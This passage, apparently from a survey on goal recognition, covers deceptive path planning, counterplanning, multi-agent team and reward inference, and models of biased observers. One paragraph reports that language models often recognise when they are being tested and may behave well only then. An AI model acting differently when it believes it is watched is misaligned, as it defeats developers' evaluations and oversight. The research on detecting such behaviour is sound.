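Keren and colleagues also consider the case where only actors heading for one sensitive goal are deceptive and will take a detour. If that goal is the international gate and a deceiver can spare two extra steps, they can follow a domestic passenger's shortest path for five of its six steps, then turn back and still arrive in time. The observer has to know how much time the deceiver can spare, which is easier when there is a deadline, such as a flight's departure. *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal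 Agents* (Wayllace and Yeoh, 2022) instead limits detours by assuming a maximum number of inefficient actions.

People's detours also follow patterns that a simple limit doesn't describe. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to predict worst-case distinctiveness from a map and a model of how the actor behaves. The behaviour model can represent someone who gives too much weight to immediate rewards, or be a network trained on human decisions. They use the predictions to choose which squares to block or unblock, and report that real people's goals were easier to recognise in the resulting environments. The predicted distinctiveness assumes that people act as the behaviour model describes, so it doesn't limit what a deceiver could do.

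A redesign helps most with neutral actors. Cooperative passengers don't need the barrier, because they can turn towards their gate at the entrance without walking any further. Deceivers have to walk at least two extra steps to hide their destination at all once the barrier is there, whereas before they could hide it for four steps without walking any further. But guards who trust the barrier may stop watching after the first step, and then a single step the wrong way is enough to fool them.

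Some redesigns make deception easier even if the guards keep watching. Under Masters and Sardina's tipping-point formula, a new wall that lengthens only the route from the start to a false goal makes that goal a better decoy. The rule against lengthening any shortest path would exclude this wall.

### Blocking an opponent before its goal is certain

An observer who wants to stop an opponent may not need to know its exact goal. In the word-building example, RED, BED and SAD all need another block on top of D. A rival who could paint the top of D so that nothing would stack on it would prevent all three words without knowing which one the builder wanted.

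*Counterplanning* is the name for this kind of planning. The version in Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipatory Counterplanning*, works as follows:

1. Use a goal recogniser to list the opponent's most probable goals.
2. Find conditions that every plan for every goal on the list requires.
3. Keep those that the observer can block before the opponent stops needing them.
4. If any remain, plan to block one. If not, wait for another action and try again.

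An observer who waits to identify the goal before acting may be too late to stop an opponent, who keeps moving in the meantime. In one example, a fugitive could be heading for a bus station, a train station or an airport, and the police can close any square they reach. No single closure would stop all three escapes. The fugitive's first move rules out the airport, but by then a police car that has stood still is too far away to close the route to the other two.

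The anticipatory version immediately moves the car towards the point with the lowest average distance to the squares worth closing. Squares that block two escapes count twice as much as those that block one. After one move, the car is near enough to close a square on the way to both the bus and train stations.

Pozanco and colleagues tested this on 100 random problems in each of four settings. The table shows how often the observer stopped the opponent, depending on what the observer did until it found a way to block the opponent.

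| Setting | Waited | Moved at random | Headed for a random target | Headed for the central point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police chase | 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Word building | 30% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Mars rover and saboteur | 70% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Companies competing for graduates | 70% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

Even random movement was never worse than waiting. However, the central point is the best choice only on average. If the fugitive in the example had been going to the airport, the car should have gone straight there. Pozanco and colleagues acknowledge that in some problems the early move loses the only chance to stop the opponent.

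Their opponent never changes its plan, even with a police car approaching. Blocking every possible goal would still work against a more cunning opponent, because it doesn't depend on recognising the goal. Once the recogniser has ruled out some goals, a feint can succeed. The fugitive could take one step away from the airport, wait for the police to commit themselves and then turn back. Suttle's planners search for this kind of opportunity to provoke the wrong intervention.

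### Why helpers can afford to wait

A degree of certainty that justifies acting against an opponent may not justify acting to help a friend. Suppose Amato and Baisero's robot is 60% sure which door the person is waiting at. Opening that door now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 points. The robot should look again first, because looking loses 12 points, including lost work, and the person will still be there, so the robot can then open the right door for 100.

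Waiting for certainty doesn't help police if they will then be too late to act. If they are 60% sure which station a fugitive is heading for, going there gives them a 60% chance of success and waiting gives them none, so they lose little by guessing wrong. That changes if the suspect may be innocent, because closing a road or detaining a traveller then does harm in itself.

A cooperative actor also makes the observer's early mistakes easier to correct. If a robot helping someone starts towards the wrong door, the person can call out or point to the right one, but a fugitive who sees the police going to the wrong station won't correct them.

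### When the actor notices

A serious objection to all active methods is that they can change the behaviour the observer is trying to interpret. A customer who ignored the guard may start acting differently once the guard follows him down an aisle.

In the two-goal example, the neutral actor steps towards its real goal 80% of the time and the misleader 20%. If a visible probe has a one in four chance of turning a neutral actor into a misleader, the next step will be towards the real goal 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). If the chance is one in two, the figure is 50%, and the step carries no information about the goal. An observer that doesn't allow for the change would still be 80% confident that the step was towards the real goal. The probe is worthwhile only if the observer learns more from the immediate reaction than it loses because later steps are less informative.

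The observer can intervene without the agent knowing. *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (Cates, Kulkarni and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a thief in a showroom who believes that the automatic doors open at random. A hidden defender chooses which door opens and tries to lead the thief into a trap. The defender can't do this indefinitely, because the thief may notice that the doors aren't random. With three doors, the same one would open three times in a row by chance one time in nine, and five times in a row one time in 81. Cates and colleagues therefore limit how many steps the defender can control, using a cautious estimate of when the thief might become suspicious.

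An observer has no reason to hide from a cooperative actor, and being visible can prompt the actor to help. For example, a person who sees a robot hesitate between two doors may point to the right one.

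## Several observers and several agents

A footballer with the ball often wants a teammate, but not a defender, to know where the next pass is going. Both watch the same movements, so a clear swing of the leg helps the defender as well as the teammate, and a feint misleads them both. The footballer needs a signal that the teammate can read better than the defender can, such as a gesture they agreed on in training.

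### Controlling what an observer can rule out

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, treat hiding a goal and revealing it as versions of one planning problem. Each action and the state it leads to produce one observation, and different actions can produce the same one. For example, a sensor on a robot's gripper might show that the robot has lifted one block off another, but not which block.

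The observer knows what the actor can do and what its candidate goals are. It keeps a list of every state the world could be in, and updates the list after each observation:

1. Take each state on the list and each action that is possible in it.
2. Work out the state that the action would lead to.
3. Put that state on the new list if the action would have produced the observation that the observer received.

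A goal is still possible if at least one state on the final list satisfies it. A plan that achieves the real goal is k-ambiguous if it leaves at least k goals possible, and j-legible if it leaves at most j possible. The real goal always remains possible because the true state is always on the list.

These definitions count only the goals that remain possible at the end, whereas legible motion is mainly about being understood early. In one of the paper's examples, a robot assembles either a chair or a table while an observer sees which type of part it is holding. Both need legs, so a robot building a chair makes its goal clear sooner by starting with the seat. But the observer will have seen the seat by the end in either order, so the definitions rate both orders the same.

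To find a plan, the program searches forward from the starting state, tracking both the true state and the observer's list. For an ambiguous plan, it first tries the states that seem closest to the real goal and whose lists seem closest to including the decoy goals. For a legible plan, it favours lists that are far from the goals the plan should rule out. It stops when the actor has achieved the real goal and the right number of goals remain possible.

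The problem is hard because there are so many possible lists. If five yes-or-no facts describe the world, there are 32 states and more than four billion lists. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Their full algorithm searches in rounds, each distinguishing the lists more finely, and will find a plan if there is one. In their tests, they ran only the first round, which solved most of the problems but can miss a plan that exists.

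Hiding a goal often takes extra actions. In one test problem, the actor had to put block A on block B, which takes six actions. An observer who saw only the type of each action could still have ruled out some of the decoy goals. The actor therefore followed a twelve-action plan, achieving the goal halfway through and then moving other blocks until all three candidate goals were possible.

Kulkarni and colleagues also demonstrated the two kinds of plan with a real robot that adds sugar to a recipe. To hide the ingredient, the robot asks a person to stir and takes sugar from an unlabelled container while the person is distracted. To reveal it, the robot asks the person to pass the labelled sugar. The researchers did not measure what people inferred.

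### One plan for a friend and an enemy

The follow-up, *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019), gives the actor two observers with different sensors. A truck has to deliver two packages. Two are available at factory A and two at factory B, so there are six possible pairs. The friendly observer has a database of barcodes that shows which factory each package came from, while the hostile observer can't tell the packages apart.

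They score a plan by its goal difference:

(goals left for the enemy − goals left for the friend) / (number of candidate goals − 1)

| Truck's load | Pairs the friend thinks possible | Pairs the enemy thinks possible | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One package from each factory | 4 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Both packages from factory A | 1 | 6 | 1 |

When both packages come from factory A, the friend knows exactly which two they are, because factory A had only two. The enemy sees the truck load two packages and learns nothing. However, the two rows are different deliveries, so if the customer needs one package from each factory, the truck can't switch to the second load just because it is easier to signal.

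The plan works only because of the barcodes. If both observers had the same sensors and started with the same list of possible states, they would rule out the same goals, so the goal difference would be zero for every plan. The actor must also know what each observer can see. If the enemy had secretly copied the barcode database, the load from factory A would leave it with only one possibility, while one package from each factory would leave it with four.

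Kulkarni and colleagues tried two planning methods. One encodes the problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, and finds the plan with the greatest goal difference for a fixed number of steps. The other adapts their earlier search and accepts any plan that meets preset limits for each observer. They ran both on 30 problems in each of three small settings, such as a robot moving around a grid. The integer program achieved larger goal differences, but the search was faster and produced shorter plans.

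Only the search could handle three larger settings with five candidate goals. Its average goal difference was 0.26 for stacking blocks, 0.24 for one delivery problem and 0.36 for another. With five goals, a difference of 0.25 means the enemy is left with one more possible goal than the friend, so a typical plan gave the friend only a small advantage. The search still beat planners that considered only one observer, partly because it was designed to reject any plan that left the enemy with fewer possible goals than the friend.

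### Possible goals and probable goals

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that if a plan leaves the enemy with at least k equally probable goals, a rational enemy has at most a 1/k chance of identifying the real one. This requires more than equal priors, because the observations must also be equally likely whichever of the remaining goals is the real one.

Suppose the enemy's observations leave two possible goals, with equal priors. The actor's planner always produces those observations when the first goal is real, but only one time in ten when the second is. An enemy who knows these rates gives the first goal a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, although the second is still possible. An enemy with a copy of the planner could learn the rates by running it for each goal. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their first paper and suggest adding randomness to the planner.

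*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2019), a survey of how agents make their behaviour easier or harder to interpret, distinguishes private plans from secure ones. A private plan leaves several goals possible. A secure plan also produces the same observations whichever of those goals is real, so an enemy can't identify the real goal by running the planner again. They suggest that Kulkarni's first method could produce secure plans if the actor first chose a sequence of observations using a random decoy and then kept to that sequence.

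The survey sorts cooperative behaviour into three main kinds. An explicable plan is one that the observer would expect, a predictable plan leaves few ways for the rest of the plan to go, and a legible plan leaves few possible goals. A robot that takes one of two equally short routes around a table is explicable from the start, but not predictable until it turns. Hiding a goal is the reverse of legibility, and hiding the next steps towards a known goal is the reverse of predictability. (Chakraborti and colleagues use "simulation" for hiding the truth and "dissimulation" for showing something false, which is the opposite of Masters and Sardina's usage.)

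Kulkarni's first framework appears in both the cooperative and adversarial halves of the survey because it can produce all of these last four kinds of plan. A plan for mixed observers belongs in both halves. Chakraborti and colleagues note that earlier work had studied the different kinds of behaviour separately.

They also found that the two halves made different simplifications. Work on cooperation usually let the observer see every action but allowed it to misunderstand the agent, while work on concealment limited what the observer could see but assumed that it understood the agent perfectly. Both of Kulkarni's papers also assume perfect understanding. This is risky for the friend, because a friend who wrongly believes that the truck can't reach factory A would rule out the real delivery.

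### Working out who is acting together

An observer watching several actors may have to work out which of them are acting together before it can interpret their actions. Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning...*, give the example of two drones flying towards neighbouring buildings. The drones could be surveying the area together, pursuing separate goals or coordinating an attack.

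The number of explanations grows quickly with the number of agents. Four agents can form teams in 15 ways, and ten agents in 115,975. Each team then needs a goal. With four agents and ten candidate goals, there are 16,710 explanations, of which 10 have all four agents acting together, 700 have two teams, 6,000 have three teams and 10,000 have everyone acting alone. If the observer knew that everyone was acting alone, it could consider the ten goals for each agent separately, which takes only 40 calculations.

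Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle (2010) showed in *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* that this difficulty is inherent in the problem. They write the observations as a grid with a column for each agent and a row for each time step. Each plan in the library is a smaller grid that gives the actions of each team member. The observer has to choose a set of plans that together account for every observed action exactly once, preferring the set with the highest total value.

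Teams can change over time. In one example with four agents and four time steps, agents 1 and 2 work together during the first step while agents 3 and 4 act alone. Agent 4 then joins agents 1 and 2 for the remaining three steps, and agent 3 continues alone, repeating a two-step routine.

Banerjee and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any other problem whose answers are easy to check. Their proof starts from exact cover, a known NP-complete problem in which one must choose groups from a list so that every item in a set belongs to exactly one chosen group. They turn each item into an agent with its own distinctive sequence of actions, and each group into a team plan containing the sequences of that group's items. Any method that always explained the agents' behaviour quickly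 could therefore solve exact cover quickly too.

The result holds even if every team has exactly three members. It also holds if the library lists every version of every plan in full, which makes the problem easy when there is only one agent. Compact libraries, which leave the order of some steps open, were already known to make recognition hard for a single agent. With several agents, having to group them into teams is enough to make it hard.

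In *New Algorithms and Hardness Results For Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (2011), Banerjee and colleagues later gave fast methods for teams that never change and have at most two members, and for some simple patterns of social connection between the agents. If teams can change, the problem is NP-complete even when these connections form a single line. In *The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (2015), they also proved that the problem is hard even for a single time step if the number of agents can vary.

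NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a recogniser can still be fast on many real problems if it discards most explanations without examining them. *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition as Planning (MAPRAP)* describes a recogniser that infers teams as well as goals. With its stricter rule for discarding explanations, it computed an average of 1.05 plans per goal at each time step in a block-stacking test, compared with 0.56 for a single agent.

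### Scoring each team separately

Thomas and colleagues use a learned policy instead of a planner or a plan library. They train one neural network by reinforcement learning to act as a member of any team with any goal. To test an explanation, the recogniser gives the network an agent's supposed team and that team's goal, then computes the probability of the agent's real action from the network's output. The network also receives the actions that some of the agent's supposed teammates took at the same moment, so its output can reflect coordination.

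The score of a team and goal is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, and the score of a complete explanation is the sum of its teams' scores. If an action would be impossible under an explanation, the recogniser assigns it a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, which lowers the score by about 23.

In the test, four agents worked in two pairs, each with its own seven blocks. A goal was a stack of two, three or four blocks in a particular order, so each pair had 42 + 210 + 840 = 1,092 possible goals. There were three ways to pair the agents and two ways to assign the pairs to the two sets of blocks. That makes 6 × 1,092 × 1,092 = 7,154,784 explanations at every step.

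Scoring the teams separately reduces this to 6 × 2 × 1,092 = 13,104 scores. The recogniser then keeps a list of the ten best complete explanations and discards groupings as follows:

1. For each grouping, add up the best score that each team has with any goal. No explanation that uses this grouping can score higher.
2. If the total is no higher than the tenth-best score so far, discard the grouping for this step.
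3. Otherwise, combine the teams' goals in order from best to worst, and stop when no remaining combination could enter the top ten.

Suppose the tenth-best explanation scores −15, and the two teams in another grouping have best scores of −12 and −9. No explanation that uses this grouping can score above −21, so the recogniser can discard all 1,192,464 of them. It can sometimes discard a grouping without calculating any new scores. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so new observations can never raise a team's score, and the grouping's old total remains an upper limit.

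Thomas and colleagues tested the recogniser on five recorded runs at each of four noise levels. At the highest level, the agents had a 20% chance at each step of choosing their actions at random. The recogniser had identified the right teams and goals by the end of every run. At the final step, it built 10 complete explanations instead of more than seven million, and its top-ranked explanation always matched that of an exhaustive search. Overall, it was only 2.4 to 2.9 times as fast as the exhaustive search, because it still had to calculate about half of the team scores, or more at the highest noise level.

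The recogniser identified the teams after an average of 1.6 steps, but without noise it needed 6.4 steps to identify both goals, which is close to the end of runs that averaged 7.0 steps. The teams were probably easy to identify because each pair had its own blocks, so an agent revealed its team when it first touched a block. The recorded runs also seem to come from the same network that did the scoring, and agents that behaved differently from that network would be harder to recognise.

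### When teams get in each other's way

Thomas and colleagues' method relies on a "non-competitive" score, meaning each team's score depends on its own members and goal but not on the other teams' goals. The recogniser can add the teams' scores together only because of this condition. They note that teams can still work in the same place, since the condition applies to the score. But such a score describes behaviour well only if teams rarely respond to each other's goals.

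Suppose one team is building the word RED out of lettered blocks, and another team takes the D away to stop it. The second team's action makes sense only given the first team's goal. A recogniser that ignores that goal can compare the action only with words the second team might be building, so it would probably conclude that the second team needs a D. The same kind of mistake can occur with friendly teams. If two of them share a crane, one may stand idle while the other uses it, and a recogniser that ignores the other team's goal may treat the idleness as evidence about the idle team's goal.

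The method could probably be extended to such cases. For each team, the recogniser could calculate the best score possible under any combination of the other teams' goals, which would still give a valid upper limit for each grouping. But the recogniser would have to calculate many more scores, and because the limits would be higher, it could discard fewer groupings. Thomas and colleagues leave shared resources for future work.

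### Inferring what interacting agents value

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers how much an agent values different outcomes, has the same difficulty with interacting agents. When there is only one agent, the observer can assume that the agent chooses whatever is best for it. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) point out in *Computational Rationalization* that a player in a game can't choose this way, because the result also depends on what the others do. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) therefore assume equilibrium play instead of optimal behaviour in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*.

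But there are several kinds of equilibrium, and they can imply different rewards. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, study five ways in which two players might settle on their strategies. Two of them are special kinds of Nash equilibrium:

- In a coordination equilibrium, each player gets the highest payoff it could get from any combination of choices.
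- In an adversarial equilibrium, neither player would be worse off if the other changed its strategy.

Suppose two food vans, A and B, park at the north end of a beach every day. They could be partners who attract a bigger crowd together, or rivals who each stay because a van that left would lose its customers to the other. The table gives invented payoffs for each van, with A's listed first.

| Where they park | Payoffs if partners | Payoffs if rivals |
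|---|---|---|
| Both north | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A north, B south | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| A south, B north | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Both south | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Parking together at the north end is a coordination equilibrium for the partners and an adversarial equilibrium for the rivals. In both cases, a van that moved south alone would lower its own payoff, so neither moves. An observer who sees both vans only at the north end can't tell whether they are partners or rivals. The observer could tell if B had to park at the south end one day, because a partner would follow to raise its payoff from 0 to 1, while a rival would stay to keep its payoff from falling from 1 to 0.

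Lin and colleagues assume that the observer already knows which kind of equilibrium the players have chosen, because the players' actions don't reveal it. For three of the five kinds, including the two above, they turn the definition into a set of inequalities that the rewards must satisfy. Usually, many different rewards satisfy them. For example, if every outcome were worth zero to both vans, parking at the north end would satisfy both definitions. The method therefore chooses the rewards that were most probable before the observer saw anything.

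They tested the approach on small grid games in which two agents walk home. In one game, the agents cooperated to maximise their combined reward. The average error in the inferred rewards was 0.0015 when the observer assumed this, and 0.104 with an older method that assumes an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The older method's error was also 0.104 when the agents really were playing a Nash equilibrium, while Lin's method for that case made no error. Most of the difference must therefore come from something other than misjudging the agents' relationship, such as how each method chooses among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour.

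The observer's prior knowledge strongly affects how well it can infer the players' rewards. In a simulated football game, Lin and colleagues inferred the players' rewards and gave them to a new player, who then played against an opponent with the true rewards. With detailed prior knowledge, such as where on the pitch a shot is valuable, the new player won 25.3% of games and lost 24.8% in one setting. With very little prior knowledge, it won none and lost 32.4%. The observer also needs to know what the players would do in every situation. When the researchers replaced the players' strategies with random choices in 15 of the 72 states of a grid game, the error rose from 0 to 0.117.

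Rewards in games that aren't purely competitive cannot be identified from behaviour alone, so *MA-UITD*, a 2026 paper on inferring rewards from social behaviour, depends on extra assumptions. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead studies the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour, and *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) presents a method that recovers such a set for competitive games. Reporting the set avoids an arbitrary choice of one reward, but the set still depends on the assumed relationship between the agents. For the two vans, a method that assumes competition would leave out the payoffs they would have as partners, however many it included for them as rivals.

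## Working out the relationship from behaviour

An observer that doesn't know whether an actor is cooperative, adversarial or neutral can infer the actor's stance and goal together. It lists every combination of goal and stance, such as "neutral and wants A", and applies Bayes' rule to them.

In the two-goal example, a neutral actor steps towards its real goal 80% of the time and the misleader 20%. Suppose the actor is a misleader with probability q and otherwise neutral, whichever goal it has. If it wants A, the probability of a step towards A is:

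0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q = 0.8 − 0.6q

If q is the probability that the agent is deceptive, the probability of a step towards A is 0.8 − 0.6q when the agent wants A and 0.2 + 0.6q when it wants B. These add up to one, so with equal priors the posterior for A after a step towards A is also 0.8 − 0.6q. Raising q from 0 to 0.1 lowers this posterior from 0.8 to 0.74. At q = 0.5 the posterior is 0.5, so the step gives no evidence about the goal, and at higher values of q a step towards A is evidence for B.

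Even at q = 0.5 the observer learns something, as the four combinations show.

| Combination | Before the step | After a step towards A |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, wants A | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Neutral, wants B | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Misleader, wants A | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Misleader, wants B | 0.25 | 0.4 |

Both goals are still equally likely, and so are both stances. But the observer now knows that if the actor wants A, it is probably neutral, and if it wants B, it is probably trying to mislead.

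More steps towards A can't distinguish a neutral actor who wants A from a misleader who wants B, because the two behave identically. With q = 0.1, a second step towards A raises the probability of A to 0.85, and no number of further steps can take it above 0.9. A naive observer would already put it at 0.94 after the second step, and would approach 1 with further steps.

Unequal priors do help. If A has a prior of 0.9 and q is 0.1, a step towards B raises the probability of a misleader from 0.1 to 0.24, because an actor who seems to want something unlikely is more likely to be pretending. Inconsistent steps are evidence against a helper. A helper steps towards its goal 95% of the time, so it takes one step each way in only 9.5% of pairs of steps, compared with 32% for the other two types of actor. One step each way is therefore more than three times as likely from either of the other types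 as from a helper. This matters because a robot can lose a lot by wrongly assuming that the actor is trying to teach it.

### Outcomes and audiences

The clearest evidence of an actor's stance often comes when it arrives. If q is 0.1 and an actor steps towards A but ends up at B, the probability that it is a misleader rises to 0.31. After a second and third such trip, the probability rises to 0.64 and then 0.88. Observers that retrain on completed journeys benefit from this evidence without representing the stance explicitly.

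Honest and dishonest signals can look identical until the outcome is known. Dragan's legible robot swings to the right to show that it is reaching for the right-hand cup, while her deceptive robot swings to the right to hide that it is reaching for the left-hand one. An observer can tell from the swing that the robot is probably not neutral, but can't tell whether it is legible or deceptive until its hand reaches a cup.

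Another clue is whether behaviour changes when the actor thinks someone is watching. An actor who doesn't care what the observer infers should act the same either way. If a customer walks past the expensive whisky on eight visits out of ten when no staff are in sight, but on only two out of ten when a guard is there, he probably isn't indifferent to the guard. This doesn't prove bad intent, because a helper also behaves differently in front of an audience, and an innocent customer may feel uncomfortable. The comparison is also impossible if the actor always assumes it is being watched, as a careful thief might.

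Developers of language models face the same difficulty when they test a model to predict how it will behave in use. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. Awareness of a test doesn't make a model adversarial, since an agent can know about an observer without wanting to mislead it. But it weakens the case for treating the model as neutral, because developers can no longer assume that it would behave the same way outside a test. They would expect good behaviour in a test both from a model that always behaves well and from one that does so only when it recognises a test. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability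 across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

### Detours that no goal explains

An observer can sometimes tell that an actor is behaving oddly without knowing what it wants. Masters and Sardina imagine a cook who might be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is wasted effort for eggs or soup, but makes sense for boiled potatoes. Heating the oven is wasted effort for all three. The cook may be confused, trying to deceive, or acting on costs or preferences that the observer doesn't know about.

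Their 2019 recogniser measures this with a "rationality measure". For each goal, it divides the cost of the best plan from the start by the cost of the best plan that includes the observed behaviour. The measure is the highest of these ratios. It equals 1 if the behaviour fits an optimal plan for at least one goal, and falls when the behaviour is wasteful for every goal. The recogniser then sets β, the strength of its belief that the actor prefers efficient plans, as follows:

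β = (rationality measure)^γ

likelihood of the behaviour for a goal ∝ e^(−β × cost difference)

The positive number γ controls how quickly confidence falls. Masters and Sardina used 2 in their examples.

This corrects the odd result in the earlier path example, where wandering raised the recogniser's confidence. In that example, both goals were 10 steps from the start, and the actor had reached a point 6 steps from the first goal and 9 from the second.

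| Steps taken so far | Rationality measure | β | Posterior for the first goal | Ramírez and Geffner's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.95 |

Masters and Sardina tried the new formula on hand-made paths across a small grid with three goals. In one, the actor walked efficiently towards the first goal and then circled back repeatedly to the same spot. The new formula gave that goal a probability of 0.98 on the first visit, 0.58 on the second, 0.43 on the third and 0.34 on the tenth, when all three goals were about equally likely. In the other, the actor zigzagged. Ramírez and Geffner's formula gave the third goal 0.98 at one corner and the first goal more than 0.99 two corners later, while the new formula gave these goals 0.63 and 0.60. At the last corner, the probabilities of the most and least likely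 goals differed by 0.07 under the new formula and 0.59 under the older one.

The adjustment never changes how the recogniser ranks the goals, so it can't find a goal that the older formula would miss. It only makes a wrong answer less confident. That works for an actor who is wandering aimlessly, but a deceiver's detour may contain information that a flatter distribution loses. An observer who inferred goal and stance together could shift probability towards the goals the actor seems to be avoiding.

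Masters and Sardina suggest treating low confidence as a sign of possible deception, or as a reason for a person to watch the same actor more closely next time. They cite an experiment in which people drew paths intended to deceive and typically produced spirals or zigzags, which this measure would detect. But it would miss many of the paths in their own earlier work on deception. An actor who walks efficiently to a false goal scores 1 all the way there, just when the deception is working best. The planned paths that avoided every truthful step were only about 15% longer than the shortest ones, so they would finish with a score of about 0.87, and a traveller who made a detour to buy a newspaper could easily score lower.

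Inefficiency also has many innocent causes. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) describes a study of how people interpret a player pushing boxes towards storage spots. In some scenarios the player took a longer path or departed from its apparent plan, as it might after changing its goal, and in others it got stuck. A change of mind is especially hard to tell from a feint because both can produce an efficient walk towards one place followed by an efficient walk to another. A single trip may not distinguish them, but a feint is more likely if the agent switches destination on every trip.

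The opposite mistake is to dismiss a deceiver as incompetent. The 2023 survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* warns that seemingly irrational agents may be rational but deceptive. It also cites evidence that treating irrational behaviour as noise can make an observer perform much worse.

### When the observer won't change its mind

To recognise deception, an observer must give up a belief that the actor has encouraged. Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021), in *Extended Goal Recognition*, model an observer who does this badly. The model is meant to help an actor plan a deception, so it predicts what a fallible person will believe. Its three parts are confirmation bias, selective attention and memory decay.

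To model confirmation bias, the recogniser uses its last set of probabilities as the priors for the next observation. It also gives each new observation a weight that depends on whether the actor is doing what the observer expected:

weight = e^(a − b − c)

Here a is the cost from the previous position to the leading goal, b is the cost from the new position to that goal, and c is the cost of the move. A move directly towards the leading goal has a weight of 1. A move of length 1 directly away from it has a weight of e^(−2), or about 0.14. The observer therefore gives full weight to evidence that supports its belief and largely ignores evidence against it.

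In one worked example, the actor zigzags between two false goals and then reaches the real one. An ordinary recogniser changes its top-ranked goal at every turn and finally assigns the real goal a probability of 0.49. The biased observer settles on the false goal that the actor approached first, and still assigns it 0.96 when the actor has reached the real goal. Masters and Sardina's measure would have lowered confidence in every goal because of the same zigzags.

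Some of this stubbornness comes from counting evidence twice, because the formula updates the priors at each step but still scores the whole remembered path. Masters and colleagues show that, in Ramírez and Geffner's grid example, updating the priors this way is enough to make the observer go on believing that the walker wants D even after the walker has reached E. Double counting would be a fault in a system built to find the real goal, but it may reasonably model someone who keeps treating old evidence as new.

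In the model of selective attention, an observer facing several events at once remembers only the one with the highest product of intensity and relevance. An event is relevant if it fits well with what the observer remembers and with an efficient plan for some goal. In one example, an actor sneaks towards its real goal while arranging a false trail to another. The false trail scores the maximum of 1 for relevance at each step, while the actor's first two real moves score 0.80 and 0.60. If all the events are equally intense, the observer remembers only the false trail, and after three steps it gives the false goal a probability of 0.99. A noisy accomplice could strengthen the effect by making the false trail more intense.

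The observer's memories also fade with every step, and it eventually forgets the weakest. Once it forgets where the actor started, it measures the actor's efficiency from the wrong place. A long walk that clearly led towards one goal may then look like a short walk towards another.

The tipping point and the worst-case number of steps that a designer calculated for the environment limit how long an actor can keep up a deception if the observer notices, remembers and believes everything it sees. If the observer does not, the actor can continue the deception past both limits.

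All the results are worked examples, so they show what the model predicts, not how people behave. Masters and colleagues cite an experiment in which people ruled out goals too quickly, committed too early and stuck to their choices, which fits the general idea. But someone watching a simple map seems unlikely to hold a belief of 0.96 in a false goal after the actor has arrived elsewhere. In the study by Savas and colleagues, the most deceptive paths misled people only until about halfway. The model is more plausible for long operations in which the observer is busy, sees many things at once and never gets a clear view of the outcome.

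### Helping and hindering

People can often tell whether one agent is helping another from a few seconds of movement. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) tested whether a planning model could reproduce these judgements. Twenty adults watched videos of a large agent and a small one in a maze containing a flower and a tree. The small agent's goal was to reach one of these objects, but its moves failed about 40% of the time. The large agent's goal was to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the small agent or hinder it. It could push the small agent and, in half of the 24 scenarios, a boulder. Participants judged the large agent's goal at four points in each scenario, making 96 judgements each.

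In the model, an agent with a social goal gets this reward:

ρ × (the other agent's expected reward) − (the cost of its own action)

The number ρ is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer, and its size shows how much the large agent cares about the small agent's reward. Moving costs 1 and staying still costs 0.1, so a push has to be worth at least an extra 0.9 to the large agent. Suppose a push raises the small agent's expected reward by 0.3. A helper with ρ = 2 gains 0.6 and stays put, while one with ρ = 5 gains 1.5 and pushes. The model works backwards from the observed moves, considering every combination of goals for the two agents and a range of values for ρ, so it doesn't need the small agent's goal as an input.

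Ullman and colleagues compared this with a model that they had fitted to the participants' answers using ten visual cues, such as each agent's distance from the objects. The table shows how strongly each model's predictions correlated with people's judgements.

| Judgement | Planning model | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Is helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
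| Is hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Helping as opposed to hindering | 0.73 | 0.44 |

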